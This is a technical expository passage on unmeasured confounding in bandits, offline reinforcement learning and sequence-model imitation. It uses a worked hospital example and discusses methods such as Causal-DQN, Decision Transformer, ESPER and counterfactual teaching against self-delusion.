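An agent that cannot observe its inclination can choose one arm for everyone, which earns 0.30 in Greedy Casino and 0.375 in Paradoxical Switching. It may know from the records that switching would earn 0.45, but not which arm counts as switching in the current round. It can still compare the best fixed arm with letting its inclination take effect unseen. Lee and Bareinboim give an example in *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018) where following the unseen inclination is better. A hidden coin toss determines the agent's natural action, and the agent wins if its action differs from the coin. The natural action always differs, so the agent wins every time by following it but only half the time with a fixed action.

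The value of a partly observable inclination lies between that of a fully observable one and a hidden one. If an agent in Greedy Casino identifies its inclination correctly with probability r, going against its perceived inclination pays 0.15 + 0.30r, or 0.39 when r is 0.8. In Paradoxical Switching, an agent that identifies its inclination correctly less than 57% of the time should ignore it and always play M2. Errors also make other people's records a less accurate starting point. An agent that thinks it prefers M1 in Greedy Casino, and is right 80% of the time, would win 21% of its bets on M1, not the 15% in the log.

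Using the log raises the reference-class problem again. Forney and colleagues assume that the people in the observational data are exchangeable with the agent, meaning that the same hidden factors shape their choices in the same way. Suppose an agent's preferences were the reverse of other customers', so that it was drawn to M2 whenever they were drawn to M1. In Greedy Casino, it would win 45% of the time by following its intuition. But the customers in the log followed theirs and won only 15% of the time. If the agent gives the log a lot of weight, and finds by trial that going against its intuition also wins only 15% of the time, it may take a long time to discover that it should follow its intuition.

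Learning can also change the agent's inclination. A gambler who has won hundreds of bets by switching may start to feel drawn to the other machine from the outset. If this happens in a fraction q of rounds, going against the inclination pays 0.45 − 0.30q. When q reaches one half, the inclination carries no information and switching does no better than tossing a coin. Beyond that point the gambler should follow the inclination, although the accumulated results still favour switching. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee's results for sequences of decisions exclude this possibility because they assume the mechanism producing the intended action stays the same at every stage.

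They discuss agents that change their minds while deliberating, and hold that only the final choice before the interruption counts as the natural inclination. This works if something outside the deliberation, such as a program that records a manager's decision, determines when to interrupt. An agent that applies the criterion to itself has no such stopping point. If it is inclined to play M1 and therefore decides to play M2, it is now inclined to play M2, and applying the table again would send it back to M1. To avoid this, it has to remember and use the inclination it had before it consulted the table.

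## Policies trained on records of other agents' choices

The gamblers in the two casinos could try a machine and see whether it paid. A program that will choose treatments or drive a car often can't learn this way, because its early mistakes would be too dangerous. Its designers can instead train it on a log of what other people or programs did, which is called offline reinforcement learning. But the log may omit something those people knew. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calls the simplest case a confounded contextual bandit. In this case, an unrecorded factor influenced both the logged action and the logged reward, and the new policy has to choose without seeing that factor.

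### Three training rules on the hospital's log

Suppose the invented hospital's log covers 1,000 patients but has no column for severity. It shows that 290 of the 500 treated patients recovered, and 360 of the 500 untreated ones. A program trained on this log will decide whether to treat new patients, also without seeing how severe their cases are. The best it can do is treat everyone, for a recovery rate of 0.70. Three common training rules all fall short:

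| Training rule | Share of new patients treated | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Value regression | 0 | 0.60 |
| Cloning | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Conditioning on recovery | 0.446 | 0.645 |

Value regression estimates the average outcome of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Its estimates are 0.58 for treating and 0.72 for not treating, so it treats nobody, as the evidential agent did.

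Cloning copies the doctors' choices without using outcomes. Without data on severity, it can learn only that the doctors treated half of their patients, so it treats a random half. Its 65% recovery rate matches the doctors', but only because the treatment helps everyone equally. If the treatment added 20 percentage points for severe patients and nothing for mild ones, the doctors' choices would raise the recovery rate by eight points and random choices would raise it by five.

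The third rule copies what the doctors did in the cases that turned out well. By Bayes' theorem, it treats with probability

P(treated | recovered) = P(treated) P(recovered | treated) / P(recovered) = 0.5 × 0.58 / 0.65 = 0.446

The same program would do better if its users asked it for failure instead of recovery. Of the 350 patients who didn't recover, 210 had been treated, so a policy that copies those cases treats 60% of new patients, and 66% of all new patients recover.

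### Why deployment may not correct the error

The hospital might hope that the program will correct itself once it is in use. Suppose it starts with the estimates from value regression, updates them as results come in, and always takes the action that currently looks best. Such a learner is called greedy. It leaves new patients untreated, and 60% of them recover, so after n new patients its estimate for no treatment is

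(360 + 0.60n) / (500 + n)

The estimate for no treatment falls from 0.72 to 0.66 after 500 new patients and to 0.61 after 5,000. But it levels off at 0.60, which is still above the 0.58 estimate for treatment. The program therefore never treats anyone, so it never gets a result that could correct the 0.58.

An unlucky run of untreated patients could push the estimate below 0.58, but the chance of this ever happening is only about one in 100,000. If the log had the same proportions but only 100 patients, the chance would be about 30%, so a larger log makes the error more likely to persist.

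A reversal does not trap the program if the action it favours performs worse than the logged figure for the action it rejected. If the doctors had treated 70% of the severe patients and 30% of the mild ones, the logged recovery rates would be 0.62 with treatment and 0.68 without. The program would begin by treating nobody. Once its estimate for no treatment fell below 0.62, it would switch to treatment, and 70% of treated patients would recover.

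Greedy learners can also get stuck without a confounder. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that a greedy learner can keep choosing an inferior "decoy" arm forever if its first few results are misleading about the other arms and the decoy's rewards stay close to their expected value. The first results in that proof mislead by chance, whereas those at the hospital mislead because the doctors are good at spotting severe cases.

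Random exploration solves the problem. Suppose the program treats one in ten new patients, chosen at random. Severity doesn't affect who is chosen, so 70% of these patients recover. If the program adds the new results to the logged ones, its estimate for treatment overtakes its estimate for no treatment after about 2,600 new patients, when both are 0.62. If it used only the new results, the ten-point difference in recovery rates would reach two standard errors after about 950 patients.

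The log can thus be worse than no data. Huang and Wu (2023) point out this danger in *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data*, and use a biased log only to set limits on how good each action could be. The learner relies on its own trials for everything else. *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) uses the logged averages directly, but its algorithm requires a bound on how far they could be from the true averages (0.12 for both actions at the hospital). The designer has to get this bound from a source other than the log.

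How the learner explores also matters. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations in which a greedy learner with strongly biased starting beliefs kept exploiting the wrong preference. Thompson sampling also lost reward because it drew its samples from the biased beliefs. A rule that took into account how much the learner would learn from each trial did better than both.

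Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use confounded recordings to guide a simulated robot's exploration. They calculate an upper limit on the reward obtainable from each state and give the robot a bonus for moving to states with higher limits. In one test, the recordings come from a controller that sees eleven measurements of a hopping robot's body, while the learner sees all of them except the angle of the thigh joint. Bonuses of this form don't change which policy is best, so a poor limit can slow learning but doesn't change the robot's goal.

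### What more data cannot settle

If the hospital cannot experiment, collecting a bigger log would reduce only the random error. With a million patients, the two estimates would be almost exactly 0.58 and 0.72, but the error that comes from how the doctors chose would be as large as before.

To see what the log does establish, split the recovery rate under universal treatment into two parts:

P(y | do(treat)) = P(y | treated) P(treated) + P(y if treated | untreated) P(untreated)

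The log contains everything needed except the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with treatment, which could be anything from 0 to 1. This gives the earlier ranges of 0.29 to 0.79 if everyone were treated and 0.36 to 0.86 if nobody were.

The width of each range is the share of patients who did *not* get that action, however many patients are in the log. With two actions, the widths always add up to 1, which is also the width of the range for the effect of treatment. Here that range runs from 0.29 − 0.86 = −0.57 to 0.79 − 0.36 = +0.43. A range calculated this way always includes zero, so no one can tell from a log alone whether a treatment does more good than harm.

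The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend them to sequences of decisions and show that narrowing the resulting bounds requires further assumptions.

A cautious designer might choose the action with the best worst case, but here that rule picks the worse action. It selects no treatment, which has a guaranteed recovery rate of 0.36, compared with 0.29 for treatment. The guarantee holds, since 60% of patients recover, but treatment is still the better choice. Choosing by best case leads to the same mistake, because no treatment has the better best case too. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) describes a planning method that mixes the worst and best cases, with an adjustable weight for pessimism. At the hospital, this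 method would favor no treatment by 0.07 whatever the weight.

The hospital does better here if it judges each new policy by its worst-case improvement over the doctors' current practice instead of by its worst-case welfare. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider both criteria in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. The hospital knows that current practice has a recovery rate of 65%. Treating nobody could lower this to 36%, and treating everyone could lower it to 29%. Neither change is guaranteed to help, so the hospital leaves the doctors in charge, and five more patients in every hundred recover than if it had maximized worst-case welfare.

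### Causal-DQN

In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) apply worst-case reasoning to video games. Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. A DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. It multiplies each reward by a fraction γ for every step of delay.

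The learner watches a demonstrator who can see more than it can. Li and colleagues assume that

- a hidden factor may influence the demonstrator's action, the reward and the next state
- the environment draws this factor afresh at every step, independently of earlier steps
- the number of possible actions is finite
- rewards lie within a known range, whose lowest value is r_min.

Under these assumptions, the true value of an action is at least

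Q_low(s, a) = P(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q_low(s′, a′)] + P(not a | s) [r_min + γ min_s′ max_a′ Q_low(s′, a′)]

Here R(s, a) is the average logged reward. The first bracket covers the occasions when the demonstrator took action a, and uses the logged data without adjustment. The second covers the occasions when the demonstrator took another action, under the assumption that a would then have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst possible state. The formula extends the lower end of the hospital's ranges to many steps.

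The training procedure is:

1. Watch the demonstrator act, and store the state, action, reward and next state.
2. Draw a random batch from everything stored so far.
3. For the action the demonstrator took, set a target equal to the reward plus γ times the best estimated value in the next state.
4. For every other action, set a target equal to r_min plus γ times the value of the worst state in a random sample of states.
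5. Adjust the network so that its estimates for all actions move towards their targets.

An ordinary DQN leaves out step 4 and updates only the value of the logged action. At the hospital, where a decision has only one step, a treated patient who recovers would give Causal-DQN a target of 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. Over the whole log, the targets average 0.29 for treatment and 0.36 for no treatment. When the lowest reward is zero, a one-step lower bound is the share of all logged cases in which the demonstrator took the action and it succeeded. The rule therefore favours actions that the demonstrator took often and successfully.

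Li and colleagues tested this on twelve Atari games. The demonstrator, a strong program trained beforehand, saw the whole screen, while the learners saw it with parts blacked out. In Pong, for example, they couldn't see the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look better in the recordings than they are.

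The main comparison included three ordinary DQNs. Two learned from the demonstrator's play, one of them with a memory for earlier frames, and the third learned by playing the masked game itself. Each learner trained for one million steps, with results averaged over five runs:

| | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrations | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
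| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |
| Mean of all twelve games, normalised | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. The DQN with a memory scored 0.09. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, even though it saw less of the screen. In Gopher, the demonstrator chases an animal through its tunnels. Causal-DQN can't see the tunnels, so it waits near the centre and reacts when the animal digs its way out.

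These are large differences, but confounding may not explain all of them. An ordinary DQN trained on demonstrations also has to estimate the value of actions that a skilled player rarely takes, and the recordings contain little data to correct an overestimate. Causal-DQN lowers all such estimates, which would help even if the learner could see the whole screen. The DQN's score of −20.8 in Pong, no better than random play, suggests that its problem went beyond overestimating the value of shots to the centre. The comparison doesn't include the same DQN trained on unmasked demonstrations, which would help to separate the two causes, or a cloning baseline, which would show how much Causal-DQN gains beyond copying a good player.

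The learner that played for itself could improve, but it learned slowly. Li and colleagues note that its scores usually began to rise after three million steps, so its results partly reflect the one-million-step limit.

The games also suited a rule that favours a good player's usual actions. Such a rule should do well if those actions remain good without the hidden information. Li and colleagues hid the parts of the screen that they found influenced the demonstrator, and they say that in Pong these parts aren't needed to win.

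The games also do not fully match the assumptions behind the guarantee. The theory requires a hidden factor that is new at every step, but the opponent's position in one frame depends heavily on its position in the frame before. According to *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), evaluating a policy from a log is much harder when the hidden factors persist. The severity of a patient's illness, for example, persists throughout treatment.

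Li and colleagues conclude that "scaling on confounded data does not scale performance", and suggest that the records of human preferences used to train language models are also confounded by factors such as emotions and social norms. The bounds support the claim about scaling, since more data of the same kind can't narrow them. The Atari comparison doesn't test that claim, because all the learners had the same training budget.

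### Assumptions that narrow the range

A method can improve on the no-assumption bounds only by assuming something about the cases in which the demonstrator acted differently. It can, for example, assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influences the choice. The marginal sensitivity model, which Jin and colleagues use, sets this limit with a single number, the largest factor by which hidden information can change the odds of treatment. At the hospital the overall odds are even, but they are four to one for severe patients and one to four for mild ones, so the number is 4. An analyst who knew this could narrow the range for treatment from 0.29–0.79 to 0.36–0.74, and the range for no treatment from 0.36–0.86 to 0.45–0.83.

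The worst-case rule would still choose no treatment. The analyst would also need to be right about the number, which can't be determined from the log. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives the tightest bounds such a model allows, but notes that the model must be correctly specified before anyone relies on them.

Knowing the *direction* of the doctors' selection would be more useful. Suppose the analyst knows, from how doctors work and not from the log, only that they tend to treat the patients with worse prospects. The untreated patients would then have recovered with treatment at least as often as the treated ones did, so universal treatment has a recovery rate of at least 0.58. By the same reasoning, treating nobody has a recovery rate of at most 0.72. The ranges become 0.58–0.79 for treating everyone and 0.36–0.72 for treating nobody, so the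 worst-case rule now picks treatment, reversing the earlier decision.

For continuous actions, such as the dose of a drug or the angle of a steering wheel, the no-assumption bounds are almost useless, because a demonstrator rarely takes the same action twice. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume smoothness. They ask where action a would have led on an occasion when the demonstrator took action a′, much as the gamblers asked about the machine they weren't inclined to play. The log contains the answer only when a and a′ are the same, but under the smoothness assumption the answer changes gradually as the difference between them grows. If a doctor gave a patient 50 milligrams, results from patients who got 55 milligrams should be a fair guide to what 55 would have done for that patient.

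In one of their examples, a robot can take a short route beside a pool of lava or a longer, safe one. The demonstrator feels the wind and moves forward along the short route only when it is safe. Stepping forward never leads into the lava in the recordings, so a standard learner that can't feel the wind overrates that move. Huang and colleagues also give their learner recordings of unskilled behaviour, which show what failure looks like, and use them to decide which bad outcomes to expect in the unrecorded cases. Their assumption doesn't help with a yes-or-no decision like the hospital's, where neither option is a small change from the other.

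*Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026) presents a successor to Causal-DQN that relaxes the pessimism in a more questionable way. The algorithm trains several value networks on the same recordings. When an action looks unlike the demonstrator's, it uses the lowest of the networks' estimates in place of the value of the worst state. Averaged over 25 tasks with camera images, its success rate was about 1.2 times that of the method it builds on. On one group of tasks, moving a single cube, the success rate rose from 65% to 81%, though a standard method called ReBRAC reached 82%.

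This approach is weak because the networks disagree mainly where they have little data. If the hospital trained ten networks on a large enough log, all ten would give 0.58 for treatment and 0.72 for no treatment, and the lowest estimate would be as biased as the average. The method may well be useful in practice, but it no longer has the guarantee that came with the worst state.

Other methods need an extra column in the log, such as a proxy for the hidden factor. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy that used a proxy earned more reward than one that ignored it in three simulated bandit problems, and its advantage grew with the strength of the confounding. How accurate the proxy must be depends on the case. Suppose the hospital's log included a nurse's guess about severity. If the guesses were right 95% of the time, treatment would look 3.6 percentage points better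 among patients with the same guess, but at 90% it would still look 1.2 points worse.

Economists also use instrumental variables, which affect the choice of action but have no other link to the outcome. If some doctors prescribe the treatment more readily than others and patients see whichever doctor is on duty, the duty roster could serve as an instrumental variable.

When the log does include the confounder, software can search for reversals. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) presents an algorithm that keeps splitting a dataset until the treated and untreated people within each group are comparable. In one example, participants in a job-training programme earned less than other people overall, but more within each of two ethnic groups. The algorithm relies on every confounder being measured, so it couldn't find the reversal in a log without severity.

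### Luck without a confounder

Conditioning on success has a second problem, which would remain even if the doctors had treated half the patients at random. The recovery rates in the log would then match the true rates, 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without, and a policy based on value regression would treat everyone. But a policy that copies the choices made for patients who recovered would treat only 0.35 / 0.65 = 54% of patients, and its recovery rate would be 65.4% instead of 70%.

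This happens because some untreated patients recover by luck, and the policy copies the decision not to treat them. In the full log, this luck is unrelated to the action. Selecting only the successful cases makes the two correlated, as in the example of the two coin tosses. The misleading correlation comes from selecting cases by outcome afterwards, not from a confounder that influenced the action before the outcome happened.

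This problem became prominent with Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that learns to predict each action in sequences of states, actions and "returns-to-go", the total reward still to come. A designer enters a high target return, and the system produces the action that usually came before such a return in its training data. After each step, it lowers the target by the reward received.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can’t Count on Luck*, show how this fails in a gambling game with three actions. The training data come from a player who chooses at random, so there is no confounder:

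| Action | Reward | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Second gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe option | always 1 | 1 |

With a target return of 5, the policy always takes the first gamble and loses 5 on average. With a target return of 1, it takes the safe option two-thirds of the time and the second gamble one-third of the time, because half of the second gambles in the data paid 1. It then loses 0.17 on average, and more data doesn't reduce this loss.

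Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a recorded sequence hit the target says nothing extra about how the environment responded to the actions. A win in the gambling game fails this test, since it means that the gamble came out well. Their repair, called ESPER, has three stages:

1. Sort the recorded sequences into clusters, while penalising any sorting that helps a second network predict the environment's random responses.
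2. Calculate the average return in each cluster.
3. Train the policy to predict actions from the state and this average, in place of the return that each sequence actually got.

In the gambling game, ideal clusters would group all plays of the same action. Only the safe option averages 1, so a policy asked for 1 always takes it. ESPER achieved this perfect score in tests, as did CQL, a standard value-based method, while Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. In Connect Four against a partly random opponent, with scores scaled so that 1 is the maximum, ESPER got 0.99, Decision Transformer 0.80 and CQL 0.61. In the puzzle game 2048, scaled the same way, ESPER got 0.81, CQL 0.70 and Decision Transformer 0.57.

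ESPER corrects for luck but not for confounding. If it sorted the hospital's original log by action, the averages would be 0.58 for treated patients and 0.72 for untreated patients. A policy given a target of 0.72 would therefore treat nobody. Its recovery rate would be 60%, compared with 64.5% under simple conditioning, because correcting for luck would make the error from confounding worse.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out conditions under which conditioning on returns does succeed. The environment must be nearly deterministic, the target must appear often enough in the data, and the target must go down by exactly the reward received at each step. If ε is the largest probability that an action has an unexpected result, α the probability of the target return in the data, and H the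 number of steps, the policy falls short of its target by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

A policy conditioned on the best achievable return is optimal if there is no randomness. But a little randomness can make it perform much worse if that return is rare in the data. In one example, with ε = 0.01, a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, but the person who produced the data chose the good action only 1% of the time. Each action therefore produces half of the successes in the data. A policy conditioned on success picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, when 99% was possible.

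Even without randomness, return-conditioned policies need complete examples of success. They generally can't combine the good first half of one recording with the good second half of another, as an algorithm that learns the value of each state can. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example in which the number of recordings needed grows like 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps, so a 20-step task needs about ten billion recordings.

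Later work has largely accepted these limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in random environments, asking for a high return favours actions that occasionally give very high returns over actions with a good average return. It also reports that a small, simple network conditioned on returns matches Decision Transformer on most standard locomotion tasks, so the results seem to come from the conditioning, not the transformer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Decision Transformer as close to conditional cloning. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), which proposes a new version of the method, notes that designers usually set the target return above the highest possible return, although a target that is too high or too low hurts performance.

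Other researchers train models to predict the best action directly instead of conditioning on returns. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a language model on sequences in which an "oracle" has supplied optimal or nearly optimal actions. In their longer tasks with fully visible states, this roughly halved the gap between the model's performance and the best possible. With this method, a bad action doesn't become a training example just because it had a lucky result. Someone still has to work out which actions are best, though. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in healthcare, experts or models could often supply the labels using logged observational data. But if an analyst used value regression to derive the hospital's labels from its log, every patient's label would be "don't treat".

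## Sequence models that take their own actions as evidence

A sequence model, such as a language model or Decision Transformer, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. To turn one into an agent, designers train it to predict an expert's recorded actions and observations, and then execute the actions it predicts. The model then predicts each new action from a sequence that includes its own earlier actions.

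Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how this can fail when the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. The model generates an action without knowing the hidden fact, then draws conclusions from the action as if the expert had chosen it. They call this self-delusion. (*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "delusion" for a different problem, false beliefs that a model holds with high certainty.)

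### The prize and the frog

In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The expert opens box 1 in half of the recordings and box 2 in the other half, and finds the prize every time.

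A model trained on these recordings predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing the hidden fact. It gives each box a probability of one half, and after seeing the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. But when the model itself picks a box at random, the correct probability of a prize is one half. The model still predicts a prize with certainty, because every recording in which someone opened that box continues with a prize.

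Let θ stand for the hidden fact, here the location of the prize. The two predictions are

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

These are the hospital's two formulas, with the prize's location as the confounder in place of severity.

The error continues after the model sees a result. If *o* is the observation that follows the action, the two posterior beliefs about the hidden fact are

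P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The two formulas differ only by the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The factor belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the action. The model's own choice depends only on what it has already seen, so it is no further evidence about θ. In the example, a model that opens box 1 and finds a frog should conclude that the prize is in box 2. The upper formula is undefined in this case because it assigns the event a probability of zero.

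According to Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, the faulty assumption is that the expert has taken every action so far and is only now handing over control. This is the same reference-class mistake, except that the agent puts itself in the wrong class after acting instead of before. An evidential agent with accurate beliefs about how it chooses would not make this mistake, because its probability of opening box 1 is the same wherever the prize is, so conditioning on its choice leaves its beliefs about the prize unchanged.

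Dropping the factor is correct only if the hidden fact came before the choice and was not affected by it. Ortega and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which the choice determines where the prize goes. A model that opens box 1 should then predict a prize with certainty. As with the hospital's table, the recordings would look the same in both cases.

### A five-armed bandit

Ortega and colleagues also use a five-armed bandit to test the two ways of updating. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10%. The model has to imitate this expert without knowing which arm is best.

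Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and loses. If it conditions on the pull, the weight for arm 3 being best is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the weight for each other arm is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that arm 3 is best is then 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33, up from 0.20 before the pull. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, the weights are 0.25 for arm 3 and 0.75 for each other arm, and the probability falls to 0.25 / 3.25 = 0.077.

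| What happened on arm 3 | Probability that it is best, conditioning | Probability that it is best, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| One loss | 0.33 | 0.077 |
| Five losses in a row | 0.89 | 0.001 |

When a model conditions on its own actions, pulling an arm multiplies by 6 the odds that it is the best arm, because the expert is six times as likely to pull the best arm as any other given arm. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so each losing pull doubles them.

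To choose its next action, the corrected model averages the expert's policy over its current beliefs:

P(a_t+1 | do(a_1), …, do(a_t), o_1, …, o_t) = Σ_θ P(a_t+1 | θ) P(θ | do(a_1), …, do(a_t), o_1, …, o_t)

An equivalent procedure is to draw a value of θ at random from these beliefs and do what the expert would do if that value were true. This is a form of Thompson sampling. Because the agent imitates an unreliable expert, it eventually wins about 55% of the time, while a learner that looks for the best arm can win 75%.

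The paper prints three runs of 20 rounds for each method. With conditioning, one run settled on the best arm, another pulled an inferior arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, and the third pulled a different inferior arm in 14. With intervening, all three runs tried several arms and then mostly pulled the best one, choosing it in 14 of their combined last 15 rounds.

Six short runs can illustrate the effect but are too little data to measure it. They are also hard to reconcile with the stated model. The expert pulls even the best arm only 60% of the time, so a model that imitates it should never give any arm a probability above 0.6. One of the conditioning runs ends with 18 pulls of the same arm, which would happen with a probability of at most about one in 10,000 under that model. The program that produced the runs probably didn't draw its arms exactly as the paper describes.

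In a larger test, Swamy and colleagues varied the reliability of the expert and of the feedback, and ran each combination 100 times for 2,000 steps. A learner that treated its own pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. A learner that treated them as evidence matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first, random choice indefinitely and was right only one time in five. A small change in either reliability could switch it from success to failure.

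A short calculation explains why the change is so abrupt. Let *p* be the probability that the expert pulls the best arm, *q* the probability that it pulls any particular other arm, and *r* the probability that the feedback is right. Suppose the conditioning learner is almost sure that a wrong arm is best, and so pulls it with probability p and the truly best arm with probability q. In each round, the log odds of the wrong arm against the best one change on average by

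(p − q) ln(p/q) − (p + q)(2r − 1) ln(r/(1 − r))

This is positive exactly when p/q is greater than r/(1 − r), that is, when seeing the expert pull an arm would be stronger evidence than seeing the result. In the five-armed bandit, p/q is 6 and r/(1 − r) is 3, so the false belief tends to strengthen. With this expert, the belief would tend to weaken if the feedback were right more than six times out of seven, so the learner would be likely to recover from a mistake at 87% accuracy but could stay stuck at 84%. The formula also fits another finding by Swamy and colleagues, that the conditioning learner succeeds in more settings when the expert is less reliable.

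### Conditioning on a goal

A model asked for an action that goes with a desired result can make a second error besides copying lucky choices. Ortega and colleagues show that it can treat the request as evidence that the result has occurred, even though asking for a result is itself an action and reveals nothing about the hidden fact.

At the hospital, 410 of the 650 patients who recovered were mild cases. A program asked for recovery therefore behaves as if the chance that its patient is mild had risen from 50% to 63%. Doctors rarely treated mild patients, so the program treated only 44.6% of its patients. If it copied the doctors' treatment rates among recovered patients at each severity, but kept the shares of severe and mild patients at one half each, it would treat 52.6%. The false inference about severity therefore pushes treatment below the doctors' rate of 50%.

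### When the error disappears

If the model can see the hidden fact, its action adds no information about that fact, so conditioning and intervening give the same predictions. This would happen in the first example if the box were glass. The same is true if the expert ignored the hidden fact, because P(a | θ) is then equal for every θ and cancels out. Ortega and colleagues think that in many domains the observations are rich enough to make the error negligible.

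A partial clue only partly corrects the error. Suppose a label visible in the recordings marks the correct box 90% of the time. The expert knows where the prize is and so opens the marked box 90% of the time, and the model does the same. The model finds the prize in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, but it still predicts a prize with certainty every time.

In text, the hidden fact may be what the writer knew or intended. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and wrongly guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so in human text the name is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model treats its own guess as equally good evidence, and goes on to repeat or elaborate on the mistake.

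The correction in a conversation depends on who wrote each word. If a person supplies the words x₁ and x₃ and the model supplies x₂, the model's beliefs about what the person knows should be

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) P(x₁ | θ) P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The model's word still matters as what the person is replying to, but it should not count as something the person was likely to say. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word as a different symbol when the model itself generated it. They also warn that adding a model's output to a later training set without distinguishing it from human writing would reinforce the model's errors.

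### Labels from the expert

The repair Ortega and colleagues propose changes what the model learns to predict. It requires an expert who is available during training, and works as follows:

1. Draw a hidden fact at random and show it to the expert but not to the model.
2. Have the model assign probabilities to the possible actions and draw one.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in the same situation, and adjust the model to make that action more likely.
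4. Discard the expert's answer and carry out the model's action.
5. Let the environment respond, and train the model to predict the response.
6. Repeat from step 2, with the model's action and the response added to the history.

The paper calls step 3 counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action never takes place, and calls step 5 factual teaching. In step 3, the training signal must not pass back through the action the model drew in step 2, which must stay fixed like any other intervention.

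In the five-armed bandit, the expert's labels change the probability that the model learns. When the expert pulls arm 3 and loses in a recording, arm 3 is best in a third of cases, so the expert's next pull is arm 3 with probability 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.27. When the *model* makes that losing pull during training, arm 3 is best in only 7.7% of cases, so the expert names it with probability 0.6 × 0.077 + 0.1 × 0.923 = 0.14. A model trained to match the expert's labels learns the lower number without being told about causes or interventions. Ortega and colleagues prove the general result that, with enough training and a flexible enough model, the predicted probabilities converge to those that treat all past actions as interventions.

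The procedure resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations a learner gets into. Researchers developed DAgger because an imitator's mistakes can take it into situations missing from the demonstrations. Ortega and colleagues consider self-delusion a separate problem, because it remains no matter how good the model is or how large the dataset. Swamy and colleagues treat it as a case of the problem DAgger addresses, and show that the repair is equivalent to FORWARD, an algorithm from 2010. The difference matters little in practice, because both accounts lead to training on histories the learner produced.

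Swamy and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated running robots. The expert knew the target speed, but in one task the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. When the learner copied recordings, giving it the last five time steps made it perform worse on average, even though this history should have helped it work out the target. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it. The results are averages over only four runs, though they agree with the theory.

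A model trained in this way still lacks the expert's information. It can eventually perform as well as the expert only if its observations reveal the hidden fact and its early mistakes don't do too much harm. With a single attempt at the two boxes, even a perfectly trained model finds the prize only half the time.

### Why recordings cannot supply the labels

The same labels are hard to get from existing recordings. Suppose a recording begins with the expert pulling arm 1, but the model pulls arm 3. The recording doesn't show what would have happened after arm 3 or what the expert would then have done. The designer could switch to another recording that begins with arm 3, but the expert in that one probably chose arm 3 because it was the best arm, so the hidden fact may differ between the two recordings.

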